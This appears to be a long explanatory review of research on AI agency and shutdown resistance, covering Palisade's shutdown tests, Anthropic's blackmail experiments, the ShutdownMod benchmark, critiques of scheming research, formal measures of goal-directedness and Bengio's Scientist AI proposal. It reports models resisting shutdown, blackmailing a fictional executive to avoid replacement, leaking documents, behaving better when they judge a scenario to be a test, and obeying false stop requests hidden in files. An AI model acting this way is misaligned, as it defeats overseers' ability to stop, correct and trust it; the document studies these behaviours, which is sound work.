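Part of the remaining dispute was about words. A critic of the Palisade post asked why it used the word "sabotage", which implies malice, rather than "malfunction" or "bug". One author replied that software can go wrong in many ways, but few of them involve stopping a shutdown that nobody had asked it to stop. Both accepted the same transcripts but disagreed about how to describe them, and the critic worried that readers would take "sabotage" to imply a desire.

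There was also a substantive disagreement about whether it is reassuring that the models were "only" finishing their task. Another reader saw no sharp break between resisting shutdown to finish the current task and self-preservation as a means to goals in general, and thought the first might be a short-sighted precursor of the second. If the task-finishing explanation is right, o3 did on a very small scale what the argument from instrumental convergence predicts.

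People who accept all of this can still disagree about the future, because experiments with simple maths problems can't show which side is right. Some expect that developers can keep putting "shutdown comes first" at the top of the instructions and that more capable models will understand and obey it even better. Others expect that a capable system with a long task will find many unwelcome ways to complete it, and that nobody can list them all in advance.

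Thorstad gives four reasons for not drawing conclusions about catastrophe from Palisade's work. The models weren't doing anything harmful, there was only one task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions eliminated it in the other models. The third reason holds only when the models were told to comply with shutdown, since all three of the most capable models nearly always resisted without that instruction. But he is right that a model's refusal to stop doing maths problems is weak evidence about what it would do if continuing would kill people. He also accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations.

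### When the model wrote that the situation was real

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, also from 2025, describes a test in which sixteen models from several developers each acted as an e-mail assistant at a fictional firm. The model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, it also had an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, that the firm was abandoning. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately blocked the honest alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable.

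The wish to finish a task explains less in Anthropic's blackmail experiments. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same aims. Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 78%, though GPT-4.1 never did. This is better evidence for something like self-preservation than the maths experiments provide. But some models reasoned, badly, that their survival was in the interest of the firm in the scenario, or doubted what the executive had said about the replacement, and Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. This kind of behaviour also doesn't require a threat to the model. In a separate test, the firm guaranteed that the model would stay in place, and all sixteen models still leaked confidential documents at least occasionally when the firm's direction conflicted with their goal.

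Instructions were also less effective than they had been for o3 and GPT-5. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. Across 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% and a test in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it had called real and 6.5% of those it had called a test.

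The model blackmailed least in the runs where it recognised the test. This is evidence against one version of the role-play explanation, in which the model plays the villain because it recognises an invented scene and gives the audience what it expects. If that were right, those runs should have contained the most blackmail. The comparison is weaker evidence against the idea that the model resembles an actor who stays in character, since such an actor would also insist that the scene was real. It also doesn't specifically support the claim that the model wants to survive, because a model that had simply learned to behave well when tested would show the same gap.

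The researchers also didn't assign the belief at random, so whatever led the model to write "this is real" in a given run may also have made it more likely to choose blackmail. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, and says it can't be sure of any conclusion from this comparison. The safest inference is that good behaviour in a test the model has recognised as a test is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

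### The comparison with talking apes

A group at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticised this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025). The paper compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which her trainers took as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for similar results, recorded every session with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

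Summerfield and colleagues make four complaints about research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. Much of it relies on anecdotes, many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, the theory is vague about what would count as evidence, and researchers describe the results in mental terms without justification. For example, they object to the claim in Anthropic's blackmail study that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems.

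Their point about controls applies to the shutdown tests. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also says that another is better, and the model wavers between them. Nobody would see a threat to humanity in that, but in their view it is formally the same as telling a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut down. If models waver just as often over dessert, the shutdown experiment has found a general weakness in handling contradictory instructions, and the result seems alarming only because of the story around it.

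This experiment is close to Chalmers's method of elimination. The researcher removes the menacing subject along with the menacing words and sees what behavior remains. The DeepMind team did something related when they removed the conflict and found no resistance. But even if the model's behavior has the same cause in the dessert and shutdown cases, the consequences differ, because an operator can more easily tolerate a model that sometimes serves the wrong dessert than one that sometimes ignores the off switch.

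Some studies already include the kind of control that critics ask for. The blackmail study had a version with neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, and no model committed blackmail in it. Researchers can also reply that controls matter less when the aim is only to show that a behaviour can happen. If a company claims that its model always obeys a shutdown instruction, one clear failure refutes the claim, even without a baseline. That reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use, or that it comes from a drive to survive.

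The complaint about mental language is hard to answer by dropping that language altogether. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study, argue that a model which fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one which recognises the harm and goes ahead. To tell the two apart, they look at what alternatives the model had, what it wrote, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. "Recognise" is a mental word, but here it marks a difference that an experiment could detect. Other researchers have become more careful with their wording. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) calls a model's choice to keep running "self-preservation-like" and adds that this doesn't demonstrate any motive or intention.

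Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors. A good actor can play a gangster who betrays his friends, but we can't infer from this how the actor treats his own. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, warns against a general habit he calls the "mimicry trap", in which people concede that a performance looks intelligent and then dismiss it as imitation. His example is how eighteenth-century readers received the poetry of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman. The claim that a model is only playing a role would become such a trap if its supporters accepted no result as evidence against it. Summerfield and colleagues use the claim to predict that behaviour in one contrived scene won't carry over to others, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

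It makes no difference to the recipient of a blackmail letter whether the model was playing a role when it wrote it. The Next Web (2026) commented that the role-playing defence doesn't separate the AI very far from the role. But the explanation matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because it suggests changing the stories from which the model learns the role.

### Models of 2026

Anthropic has tried something like this. *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of work by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), reports that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve the model's behaviour in a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, did improve its behaviour in tests that looked nothing like this material. This fits the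 role-play explanation, though the stories might also work by changing the model's aims, whatever role it is playing.

According to Anthropic, as reported in The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original evaluation. Training on similar prompts can lower that score without improving behaviour elsewhere, so a zero is less reassuring than it sounds. Lynch and colleagues found new failures in 2026 models, including covert changes to code and deliberate mislabelling, all in simulations they had designed to bring such failures out.

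Researchers have also begun to study whether models protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models running, and did so more when they knew that other models existed. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A drive for self-preservation doesn't predict this behaviour, so anyone who attributes such a drive to models needs a further explanation for why they protect others.

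*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of how models respond to shutdown requests. It took recordings of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks, inserted a request to stop at various points, and recorded how seven current models responded. The models could use a digital signature to check whether the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real programmers' work. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

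These rates are far below Palisade's, but the two tests measure different things. Palisade counted runs in which a model got past a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues counted any failure to stop, including asking for a delay or carrying on with the work, and their models had information on who was entitled to stop them. Without the signature check, non-compliance on the second set rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23.0% for Fable 5. Some of this non-compliance may be sensible caution, since an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid false stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one.

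When the models gave reasons for carrying on, the common ones were that the request looked suspicious, the task came first, or the work was nearly finished. The researchers don't take these reasons as proof of motive. The differences between the six kinds of request are perhaps better evidence. On all three sets, the models complied most often when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. Cancelling the task removes the reason to resist if a model is trying to finish its work, but leaves it unchanged if the model is trying to stay switched on.

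On the first set of tasks, a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget had the opposite effect, producing more non-compliance than any other request. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 responded to one such order to stop by writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another run, it checked a shutdown request and received confirmation that it was genuine, but still asked for a delay because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work, so ambiguity about who was asking can't explain its response.

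## A formal definition of an agent, and what it settles

Much of the argument over the shutdown experiments was about what the models would have done if something had been different, such as the wording of the instructions or the timing of the shutdown. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of question to define an agent. They propose that a system is an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do in each situation.

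For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become less sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The definition excludes the rock because the rock would do the same thing whatever the consequences, though someone who looked only at results might credit both the firm and the rock with a goal.

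### The test, step by step

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure, which they illustrate with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% of the time if it chooses left.

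1. List the variables: the mouse's choice, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Change how one of them works, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. Suppose the ice now sends it the wrong way 75% of the time. Choosing left now gets the cheese 70% of the time, so a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to left.
3. Check that it switched because of the consequences. Arrange things so that its choice has no effect on where it ends up. If its rule still changes whenever the cheese moves, something other than the consequences is changing it.
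4. Find out what it is after. Arrange things so that where it ends up has no effect on whether it gets the cheese. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means.

The Google DeepMind researchers did something like the fourth step when they sent the shutdown message after the models had submitted their answers. By then, staying on could no longer help the models finish the maths.

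A thermostat fails at the second step. Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that it blows cold air. The room gets cold, the thermostat signals for heat, the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps signalling. But if the designers had known the heater worked this way, they would have built the thermostat to send the opposite signal. So Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but is one together with the process that created it.

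The same thing happens with most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. Suppose a program learns in a simulator to steer a warehouse cart, and its engineers then freeze it so that it stops learning. If somebody swaps the left and right controls, the frozen program won't adapt and will keep steering into the shelves. If the engineers train it again with the controls swapped, the training process will adapt and produce a program that steers the other way.

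Two people who know all this could still argue about whether the cart is an agent, if one counts the training and the other doesn't. That dispute would be verbal, but it matters whether the training is still going on. If the company has frozen the program, a worker who blocks an aisle on Monday will see the cart behave the same way on Friday. If the company retrains the program every night on the day's deliveries, the cart may have learned to get round him by Friday.

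Language models fit this division less neatly. Developers usually freeze them before release too, but a frozen model can still use what it reads. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a human in ordinary language that an action now has a different effect. The same is often true of a language model. If a user tells it that the left button now turns the cart right, and it starts pressing the other button, it has adapted without retraining.

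### A safety analysis that the test corrected

The test can also uncover a factual question that people had overlooked. Some people worry that systems that recommend videos or articles will push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for real clicks. A diagram of causal influences seemed to show that such a system would have no incentive to change users' opinions.

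Kenton and colleagues asked what would happen if people started to react differently to the recommendations. If engineers build the user model from past clicks, as they commonly do, the change will show up in the data, then in the predictions, and then in what the system recommends. The system would then adapt to how it influences people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent. If the engineers get the predictions another way, the proposal might work. Both possibilities fit the original diagram, so engineers who agreed on the diagram could still disagree about whether the system was safe.

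### A number for goal-directedness

While the causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It builds on Dennett's idea that we can attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and measures how much the attribution helps.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right. The researcher assumes a goal, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and models how something with this goal would behave. An animal can want cheese and be bad at finding it, so there is a separate model for every level of success. Each model is as random as possible while still reaching that level, which is where the term "maximum entropy" comes from. For a single choice, the model gives each option a probability proportional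 to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected value and β is how strongly the system favours better options. If β is zero, the mouse is equally likely to go left or right.

The score is the advantage that the best of these models has over a coin flip in predicting what the system actually does:

MEG = max over m of E[ log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here s is what the system observes, d is its choice, n is the number of options, m is one of the goal-based models, and E is the average over the system's real behaviour. If the system makes several choices, the formula adds their terms.

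Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that option a probability of 0.8, which requires a β of about 0.69. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The coin flip's average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats (units based on natural logarithms), or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

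Even with a score of 0.19, the evidence accumulates over repeated trials. If the mouse goes to the cheese in eight of ten trials, that record is about seven times as likely under the goal-based model as under coin flipping. If it does so in 80 of 100 trials, the record is more than 200 million times as likely.

If the cheese was equally often on either side, a mouse that always turned right would score zero, even though its behavior was perfectly predictable. A mouse that ran *away* from the cheese 80% of the time would score 0.19, because it would be unlikely to avoid the cheese that often by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give this score a minus sign.

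The two definitions treat the thermostat differently. In normal conditions, a working thermostat always picks the better of its two signals, so it gets the highest possible MEG score for keeping the room near the set temperature. It isn't an agent by the causal test unless we include its designers. Supporters of either definition can still agree that it will keep the room warm until somebody rewires the heater. MEG describes its behaviour before the rewiring, and the causal test describes its behaviour afterwards.

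This limits what we can infer about safety from a high score. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions the data came from, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can change when conditions do. So we couldn't use a high score for keeping a warehouse stocked to predict how the system would treat the technician. The causal test does cover behaviour under changed conditions, but somebody has to create those conditions.

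### When nobody knows the goal

With real systems, researchers often have to guess the goal. They can compute MEG for many possible goals and report the score of the one that fits best, but some goal will always fit. A system that always responds in the same way to the same input perfectly achieves the goal of responding in exactly that way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

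The researchers' solution is to choose some outcomes in the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and to search only among goals that concern those outcomes. If they leave out the outcome the system is really pursuing, the system's score will be misleadingly low.

One of their experiments shows how the search can pick the wrong goal. They took programs that moved optimally through a small grid towards a target area, and made the area larger. The score for the true goal fell, because even random wandering often hits a large target. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the programs always went to the nearest part of the target, as if that part were the whole goal. An experimenter would have to block the nearest squares to see that the programs would also go to the rest.

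Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might or might not go for cheese it could only eat later. Every added detail gives a slightly different goal. They think a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. They also object that MEG treats the system as though it were alone. If a second mouse sees the first one walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations soon become intractable when each is guessing about the other. AI agents that deal with people and one another will often be in this position.

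The problem of detail seems less serious than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If "this cheese" and "any cheese" are really different goals, they lead to different behaviour in some situation, and a researcher can swap the cheese and watch what the mouse does. If no swap could tell the two goals apart, then which one the mouse *really* wants makes no difference to what it will do. The problem is harder in practice because nobody can try every swap. For a system that might behave differently once it had real power, the most informative experiment would be to give it that power, which nobody should want to do.

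### A language model in a maze

A system can also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and counting its successes won't distinguish this from a lack of interest. Tom Everitt, who worked on both definitions above, has since proposed another measure with other researchers. Rajcic and Søgaard describe it as first estimating what a system can do, then checking how fully the system uses those abilities on a task.

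In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by looking inside a model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, text maps of walled grids and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a quirk of the layout.

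When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Some people might say it wanted the key, while others would say it had read a lot of text in which keys turn out to be useful. One way to make progress without the word "want" would be to tell the model explicitly that the key opened nothing and see whether it still made a detour to get it.

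Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map makes it easier to tell a model that isn't pursuing the goal from one that has misjudged where the goal is. The study covers one small model in a toy world, so it provides little evidence about the behavior of much larger models that run for days on a company's computers.

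### Choosing a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without choosing a frame of reference. They start from a common account with four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes.

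The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick may count as part of the person using it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues accept that this applies to their own test. If the researcher leaves what the mouse is after out of the model, the procedure will label a means to it as the goal.

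We could say that even a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20° has the goal of setting rooms to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude these cases, we need a principle for deciding which goals count. A program that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive if we look at its responses, which vary with the input, but not if we look at its rule, which never changes.

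Abel and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that these choices are arbitrary, and leave a formal proof for later. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because speed also depends on a frame of reference and is not a matter of opinion. A cup of coffee on a train is at rest relative to the table but moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Someone standing on the track has good reason to use the track's frame, since it gives the speed at which the train would hit them.

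People who ask about AI agents also usually have a purpose that favours one frame. A worker who will share an aisle with the warehouse cart for a year should count its nightly retraining as part of the system, but one who only needs to know what the cart will do in the next ten seconds can leave the retraining out. If the two disagree about whether the cart is an agent, they will probably stop once each has explained what they counted as part of the system. Abel and colleagues mention one principle for choosing a frame, which is to prefer the one that best predicts or explains what the system does.

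### Profiles in place of a yes or no

Another approach is to describe a system along several dimensions instead of asking whether it is an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5, and applies them to several systems, including Waymo's driverless taxi and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

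| Dimension | AlphaGo | Waymo taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (acting without outside direction) | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy (power to affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter) | 1 | 4 |
| Goal complexity (how hard its goals are to plan for and balance) | 2 | 4 |
| Generality (range of tasks) | 1 | 2 |

AlphaGo and the taxi have similar autonomy but very different efficacy, because AlphaGo can affect only a game and the taxi can run somebody over. Calling both systems agents, or neither, would hide this difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system with very restricted autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. The same language model can also move up the scale when a company gives it new tools, so its profile needs updating when the product changes.

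The levels are rough judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their scale for efficacy as a heuristic. A more specific problem is that the top level of goal complexity requires a system to generate its own goals. This combines agency in the own-goals sense with skill at difficult planning, but a system might carry out very complicated plans for other people without ever generating a goal of its own. Anyone worried about AI systems that set their own goals should therefore ask about that separately.

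Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of 67 systems available by the end of 2024, without defining "AI agent". They note that the term has no widely accepted definition. Instead, they looked for some combination of four properties: a system can reach a goal without detailed instructions, affects the world with little human mediation, acts as if it were pursuing an objective, and makes and follows plans with many steps.

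The index left out systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, and many customer-service products that their makers call agents. Its findings are useful whether or not any of its entries is "really" an agent. Developers had published documentation for 47 of the 67 systems, but a safety policy for only 13 and the results of outside safety tests for six. A looser standard for inclusion would have changed these proportions, which matters little in a survey. The standard would matter a great deal in a law that imposed duties on whatever counted as an agent.

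### A missile and a courier

Suppose a guided missile is heading for a warship and a courier is driving to a customer's address. Whenever there are two ways to turn, each takes the better one 95% of the time. Both score about 0.49 nats per turn for reaching their targets. If the missile can also detect a reversed fin and compensate for it, as the courier could if his van pulled to the wrong side, then both pass the causal test.

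Given these results, we should expect the missile to follow if the warship changes course, and the courier to follow if the customer moves house. A single obstacle probably won't stop either. A regulator could reasonably require that somebody be able to call back anything that scores this highly and can do serious damage. People who disagreed about whether the missile "wants" to hit the ship could agree on all of this.

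If the missile hits a ferry, people will ask who launched it, who chose the target, and whether the manufacturer had tested the sensor. They won't blame the missile itself. If the courier hits a cyclist, he may well have to answer for it, perhaps along with his employer. He can understand why he ought to slow down near a cyclist, he could have refused an impossible schedule, and the prospect of a penalty gives him a reason to drive carefully. Neither MEG nor the causal test measures any of these things. Researchers could try to measure them, but people would still have to decide which of them make it fair to blame somebody.

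The causal test isn't designed to separate the parties to a lawsuit either. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, Kenton and colleagues' procedure counts them as a single agent, which the researchers regard as an error and hope to correct. An insurer deciding whether the owner or the manufacturer should pay for the robot's mistake would need to tell the human and the robot apart.

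Either side in an argument about responsibility could still use a score. If the missile had a very high level of autonomy, its manufacturer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the turn towards the ferry. The passengers' families could reply that this unpredictability was why somebody should have been watching it.

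## Scientist AI, a proposal to build capable systems without agency

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to define what makes an AI system an agent and then build systems that leave some of it out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call such a system a *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain events and estimate how likely they are, but it wouldn't pursue goals. If a health ministry wanted to reduce deaths from malaria, an AI agent might start ordering bed nets, whereas a Scientist AI would only estimate how well each plan was likely to work. Because the design depends on leaving out parts of agency, a mistake about what agency consists of could make the system unsafe.

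### The parts of agency

Bengio and colleagues say that agency has three components, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Intelligence* covers its knowledge and its ability to learn and reason. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome in the world over another, all else being equal. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would deal with most of the danger. Their design keeps intelligence, removes goal-directedness and, as a second precaution, limits affordances to answering questions with probabilities.

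The Scientist AI proposal defines goal-directedness broadly. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts cat photos from dog photos doesn't qualify if it is trained only to give accurate probabilities, but it does if its makers artificially weight cats twice as heavily as dogs in training. By that standard, even a smoke alarm biased towards false alarms has a kind of preference.

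A language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed under this definition. Developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Even without that training, a user can describe a character with a goal and have the model write what the character would probably say.

### How it would learn

One part of a Scientist AI would generate theories to explain the data. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Each theory gets a weight:

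weight ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

The first factor is larger for shorter theories, and the second is larger for theories that make the data more likely. If two theories fit the data equally well but one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight.

Suppose a theory with 90% of the weight implies a 10% chance that a drug damages the liver, and a rival theory with the other 10% implies a 60% chance. The system should answer 15%. If it considered only the leading theory, it would answer 10%, and a hospital that rejects any drug with a risk above 12% would accept this one.

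Most of the available data is text people wrote, often with goals of their own. So the designers would record "someone wrote X" and leave open whether X is true. If a thousand people write online that a diet cures arthritis, a model that learns to imitate them will repeat the claim. A Scientist AI would instead have to explain why they wrote it, perhaps because the diet works or because they are selling it. Likewise, given a story in which an AI begs for its life, it would have to explain why someone wrote the story, rather than imitate the AI in it.

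*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement called *consequence invariance*. Training may not reward the system for the effects of its answers. A weather forecaster who met this requirement would give the same chance of rain whether or not the forecast would spoil a wedding. Engineers may later record the effects as ordinary data for training a new version, but they may not keep whichever version had the effects they liked. The requirement is nearly the reverse of the causal test proposed by Kenton and colleagues, which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects.

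### A check on other systems

Bengio and his colleagues accept that companies may build powerful agents anyway, so they also propose using a Scientist AI as a *guardrail*, a check on another system's proposed actions. Suppose the AI system that stocks a warehouse proposes to cancel a technician's access card an hour before he is due to shut the system down. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the proposal breaks the company's safety rules under at least one plausible reading of them. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, separate software would block the proposal. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar check on an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends other controls that are partly independent of the predictor.

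The threshold encodes a preference for safety over harm, so on the broad definition above, the guardrail as a whole is slightly goal-directed, even if the predictor inside it isn't. The designers respond by putting the preference in ordinary code, where people can read it and argue about it.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build the Scientist AI. At its launch in June 2025 it had 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Much of its work published since then is theoretical, including the safety argument of 2026 and a non-technical overview. LawZero also lists experiments in which existing language models could detect and locate disturbances that researchers had introduced into the models' internal activity. In July 2026 the chip company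 NVIDIA donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the Scientist AI.

The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate aim is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional essay from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't run anything like the shutdown experiments on a Scientist AI. The 2026 paper gives requirements for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but no finished algorithm.

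### Two readings of "without agency"

Some people use "agency" to mean the capacity to originate one's own goals, and deny that any present system has it. To them, a proposal to build AI without agency offers to remove something that present systems already lack. Bengio's public statements are open to this objection. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) quotes him as convinced that AI systems can be built with no hidden goals or agendas of their own. A critic could reply that some existing systems, such as driverless taxis, already have no agendas of their own.

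If agency means choosing actions for their effect on some outcome, the proposal asks for a real change of design. Engineers would have to stop rewarding a model for pleasing people, keep it from carrying memories from one question to the next, and deny it the means to act directly. Someone who thinks AI systems have no ends of their own could accept all three changes and still object to saying that they remove agency. The dispute is verbal to that extent, but a system with no ends of its own may still choose actions for their effects, and the proposal is meant to change that.

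The two senses also leave out a case that matters here, a goal that training instils by accident. Nobody set that goal, but the system didn't originate it in any philosophically demanding sense. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post by Bengio, describes agents that had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". Bengio and colleagues call the resulting behaviour *implicit agency*, and it is the main thing they want to prevent. A critic can agree that it happens without granting that a machine has ends of its own.

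### Whether tools lose to agents

The idea is older than LawZero. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it. He called this kind of system a *tool*, as distinct from an *agent*, which would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

Readers of a web forum later tried to explain the difference between a tool and an agent without using either word. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, the person who asked had supposed that an agent has its own goals and a tool has goals set by someone else. Others answered that an agent carries out a plan while a tool reports one, regardless of whose goals they are. By their definition, "take me to my house" calls for an agent and "what's the quickest route to my house?" calls for a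 tool, though the passenger chooses the destination both times.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that tool AIs will lose out to agent AIs. The economic half of the argument is that people want to be at their destination, and directions are only a substitute. Human supervision also slows a system down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can never make those decisions more than twice as fast.

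Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. Part of this disagreement with Bengio is verbal. Gwern counts it as a kind of agency when a neural network chooses which parts of its input to focus on, but a network can do that without preferring any outcome in the world, so Bengio and colleagues could allow it in a Scientist AI. They also describe how such a system could propose the experiments that would most reduce its uncertainty and leave people to run them. They warn that a system that seeks information might find ways to tamper with its source, and they would exclude experiments that involve such tampering from those it may consider.

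The economic disagreement would remain even if the two sides changed their vocabulary. According to Infobae, Bengio accepts that the prospect of quick profits and lower costs pushes most leading laboratories towards autonomous agents. A guardrail partly answers this pressure, because a company can keep its agent and add a check that works faster than a human supervisor. But Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. If Gwern is right that agents learn better, a guardrail that learns only from fixed data will fall behind just when the agents become most dangerous. Only a working Scientist AI could show whether this would happen.

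### Whether a predictor could acquire goals

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world, because people act on the predictions. Suppose everyone trusts a system's forecasts about banks. If it gives a bank a 2% chance of failing this week, depositors stay calm and the forecast is about right. If it says 95%, they rush to withdraw their money, and that forecast is about right too. Either forecast would be accurate, so something other than accuracy must determine which one the system gives, and that could be a hidden goal.

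The 2025 proposal was to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 version, the system can also estimate the effects of publishing each forecast, and separate code then chooses between the forecasts using rules that people can inspect, unlike rules hidden in a neural network. Someone still has to specify in those rules that bank runs, for example, are bad.

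A harder worry is that training could produce a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that a theory with a hidden agenda written into it would be longer and so would get less weight. That bears on the theories more than on the neural network that weighs them, which might have acquired habits of its own. In the 2026 paper they address the network with a theorem:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

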